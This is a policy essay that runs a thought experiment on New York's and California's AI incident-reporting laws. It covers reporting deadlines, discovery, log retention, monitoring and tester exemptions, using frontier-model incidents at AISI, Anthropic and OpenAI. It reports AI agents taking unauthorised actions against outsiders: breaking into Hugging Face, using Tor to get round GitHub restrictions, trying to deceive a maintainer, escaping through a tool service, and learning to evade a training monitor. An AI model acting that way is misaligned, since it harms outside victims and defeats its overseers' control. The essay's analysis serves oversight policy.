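Neither legislature trains or tests frontier models, so neither could break its own rule. The closest governments come is testing other people's models. AISI is British and had no part in writing either law, but it can stand in for any government tester. It doesn't train frontier models, so its experience is no guide to incidents during training.

Anthropic is a better match. It trains frontier models, tests them, and endorsed SB 53 before the governor signed it.

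### Removing the exemptions

Both laws place the duty on developers, which leaves out AISI and most other testers. In this exercise, the duty instead falls on anyone who runs a frontier model, and an incident is any unauthorised action by the model against an outside person or organisation.

This invented rule is much broader than either statute, so breaking it would not necessarily break the law. New York's act is not yet in force. In California, an emergency services official told a hearing on 10 August that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. LawAI says it is "far from clear" whether the break-in would trigger reporting under either state's law.

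### Running the clock

The table compares the July 2026 incident at AISI with two of Anthropic's, including the January one that the company disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Where Anthropic gave only a month, the table gives the shortest and longest possible intervals.

| | Event | Discovery | Publication | Event to discovery | Discovery to publication |
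|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | From 25 July | 28 July | 4 August | 3 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, earliest incident found in July | April | 24 July | 30 July | 85 to 114 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic, incident found in August | January | August | 9 September | 182 to 242 days | 9 to 39 days |

Every publication came more than 72 hours after discovery, but publishing takes longer than sending a confidential report. AISI first worked with GitHub, the site its agents had used, to remove what the agents had left there. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after identifying its first three incidents. A report under either law needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. AISI knew the main facts within about an hour of the alert on the morning of 28 July, so it could probably have filed before New York's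 72-hour deadline on 31 July. California's deadline would have been 12 August.

The authority's total wait has two parts:

time until the authority knows = time from event to discovery + time from discovery to report

Both deadlines limit only the time from discovery to report. If AISI had used all the time allowed, the authority would have known after 6 days under New York's deadline and 18 under California's. For Anthropic's January incident, it would have known after at least 185 and 197 days. New York's stricter deadline would have shortened the wait by two thirds for AISI, but by only about 6% for Anthropic.

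A company that finds a January incident at noon on 20 August complies with the 72-hour rule if it reports the incident by noon on 23 August, even though the authority will have known nothing about it for about seven months. The reporting period might never begin for a company that never reads its logs.

### What breaks, and why

The deadlines look workable, but the rules around them raise problems, starting with who has to know about an incident before the company has "discovered" it. Some OpenAI staff noticed their agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the company did not grasp its extent until a security alert on 19 July. If the staff's knowledge counts, a 72-hour deadline would have expired by early June, before the agents broke into Hugging Face; otherwise, it would have expired on 22 July. New York's "reasonable belief" wording helps a little, but it doesn't specify whose belief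 counts.

The required contents of a report are also incomplete. They include the date of the incident but not the date of its discovery, so an official couldn't tell from them alone whether the report was on time. A developer that learns more after filing "may" send a correction but doesn't have to.

Limited capacity to detect incidents is part of the reason for the long delays. A lack of will does not seem to be the main cause, since AISI and Anthropic both published accounts that embarrassed them. AISI's alert went off because an agent used the Tor anonymity network to get round restrictions on GitHub, and an agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. Anthropic admits that it generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact. Casar (2026), the congressman who questioned the company, complained that nothing in its answers suggested its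 own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

But Anthropic had the resources to look sooner, and neither reporting deadline gave it a reason to, so the rule is at fault for that part of the failure.

### Amending the rule

It makes more sense to require companies to search their records for incidents than to start the reporting deadline when an incident occurs. If the deadline ran from the incident, the one for the January incident would have expired about six months before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report. Such a rule would be impossible to follow in cases like this, and it would punish a company that searched its records as much as one that didn't.

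The easiest amendment is to add the date and manner of discovery to every report, define discovery to include what the staff running the model know, and make corrections compulsory. This would take a few lines on a form and some training. However, companies may write vaguer first reports if they have to correct them later, and may discourage junior staff from writing down their suspicions. Limiting compulsory corrections to facts, such as dates and the number of victims, would help with the first problem, and protecting employees who raise an alarm would help with the second.

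The next proposal is a duty to keep logs. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from its tests and who was responsible for reading them, and a statute could usefully require answers to both questions. The January incident went unnoticed for up to 242 days, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the evidence. Keeping them for a year would have been enough. Storage is fairly cheap, but the logs may contain working attacks, stolen passwords and victims' data, which would make them a target for thieves. A small tester with weak security might reasonably prefer to delete them.

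Logs are useful only if someone searches them. After finding the January incident, Anthropic ran a wider search in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts. At an illustrative price of five cents per transcript, that would cost $460,000, while AISI's check of around 40,000 old transcripts would cost $2,000. The burden is therefore much smaller for a tester that runs fewer tests, although people still have to investigate whatever the model finds. Opponents can point out that Anthropic's wider search found nothing new of similar severity, which is a reason to limit the duty to the riskiest tests, such as those with reduced safeguards.

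Live monitoring can stop an incident as well as reveal it. *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. OpenAI was already spending more on monitoring by then, so its support is weak evidence that a smaller company could comply. False alarms would interrupt legitimate tests. A subtler risk is that a model may learn to evade the monitor during training, and Anthropic had to modify its classifier for that reason. A law should therefore require that someone can detect and stop a dangerous run quickly, but leave the monitor's design to its operators.

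Extending the duty to evaluators would cover cases like AISI's. A tester can already report an incident as a member of the public, but officials don't have to review such reports. Every testing organisation would need someone on call, and some reports would be duplicates. Academics and volunteers might also give up testing for fear of a fine, which would be a real loss in such a small field. Fining only those who conceal an incident would reduce that risk. Making developers report on behalf of their testers would be simpler, but a developer would then control reports about its own model.

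A government tester also needs someone to report to. In California, developers report to the emergency services office, Cal OES. If AISI reported only to its own department, it would be telling bosses who may be just as embarrassed. A national auditor or a separate cybersecurity agency would be better, provided it could demand the logs. But the recipient would need staff with the right clearances, and one more office would hold dangerous details. Opponents could add that ministers already answer to Parliament for AISI, which published its account within a week though no law required it. That is a fair point about this incident, but it may not hold for one that a minister would rather hide.

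Finally, the definition could include unauthorised actions against outsiders even when nobody gets hurt. Officials might then receive too many trivial reports, especially if each action counted separately. AISI listed 19 actions but described them as a few connected behaviours, so one report per connected episode would be enough. The drafter could also exclude minor events, such as an agent visiting a public website it was told to avoid.

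### Going round again

Suppose the amended rule requires a monthly search of the logs, allows a week to complete it, and keeps New York's three-day deadline. An authority should then learn of an incident within about 31 + 7 + 3 = 41 days, instead of at least 185. With California's 15-day deadline, it would be 53 days.

Applying this rule to Anthropic reveals another gap. Its July search covered only tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and missed the January incident. A monthly search with the same scope could have missed the incident every month. The duty therefore has to cover every high-risk test, including those the tester believes are offline.

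A drafter can stop when another round finds only problems that aren't worth fixing. After that, real reports are a better guide than thought experiments. From 2028, New York's office must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the law, and its publication would be a natural time to repeat the test.

### What testers may need to do differently

Removing every exemption helps find defects, but some exemptions should then be restored. Testers, for instance, may need a model without its blocking classifiers, a version that developers shouldn't give to ordinary customers. Both state laws already allow for this to some extent, since giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. A developer can therefore have a model tested before publishing the report required at release.

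The permission should depend on the work being done rather than on which institution does it. A developer's own testing team needs it as much as AISI does, but a government office that uses a chatbot to draft letters doesn't need it.

Anyone who gets the permission should also have to replace the protection they remove. A classifier protects strangers from a model's attacks, so a tester who switches it off needs another way to protect them. Anthropic asks its outside testers to allow no connection except the one to the model, and to keep the access keys outside the test environment. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. Being able to do so is a sensible condition for any exception. AISI opened the connection partly so that agents could download tools. A local store of tools might have met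 that need, although OpenAI's agents escaped through a service of that kind.

Testers also have a good reason to delay publication while victims secure their systems. That doesn't justify delaying a confidential report to the authority, which may be able to warn other possible victims.

The laws' exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" is also reasonable. If a test tries to get a model to deceive its developer and succeeds 200 times, filing 200 incident reports is unnecessary. But the exception should end when the model affects someone outside the test. The maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in an evaluation, and the test's purpose did not change the danger he faced.
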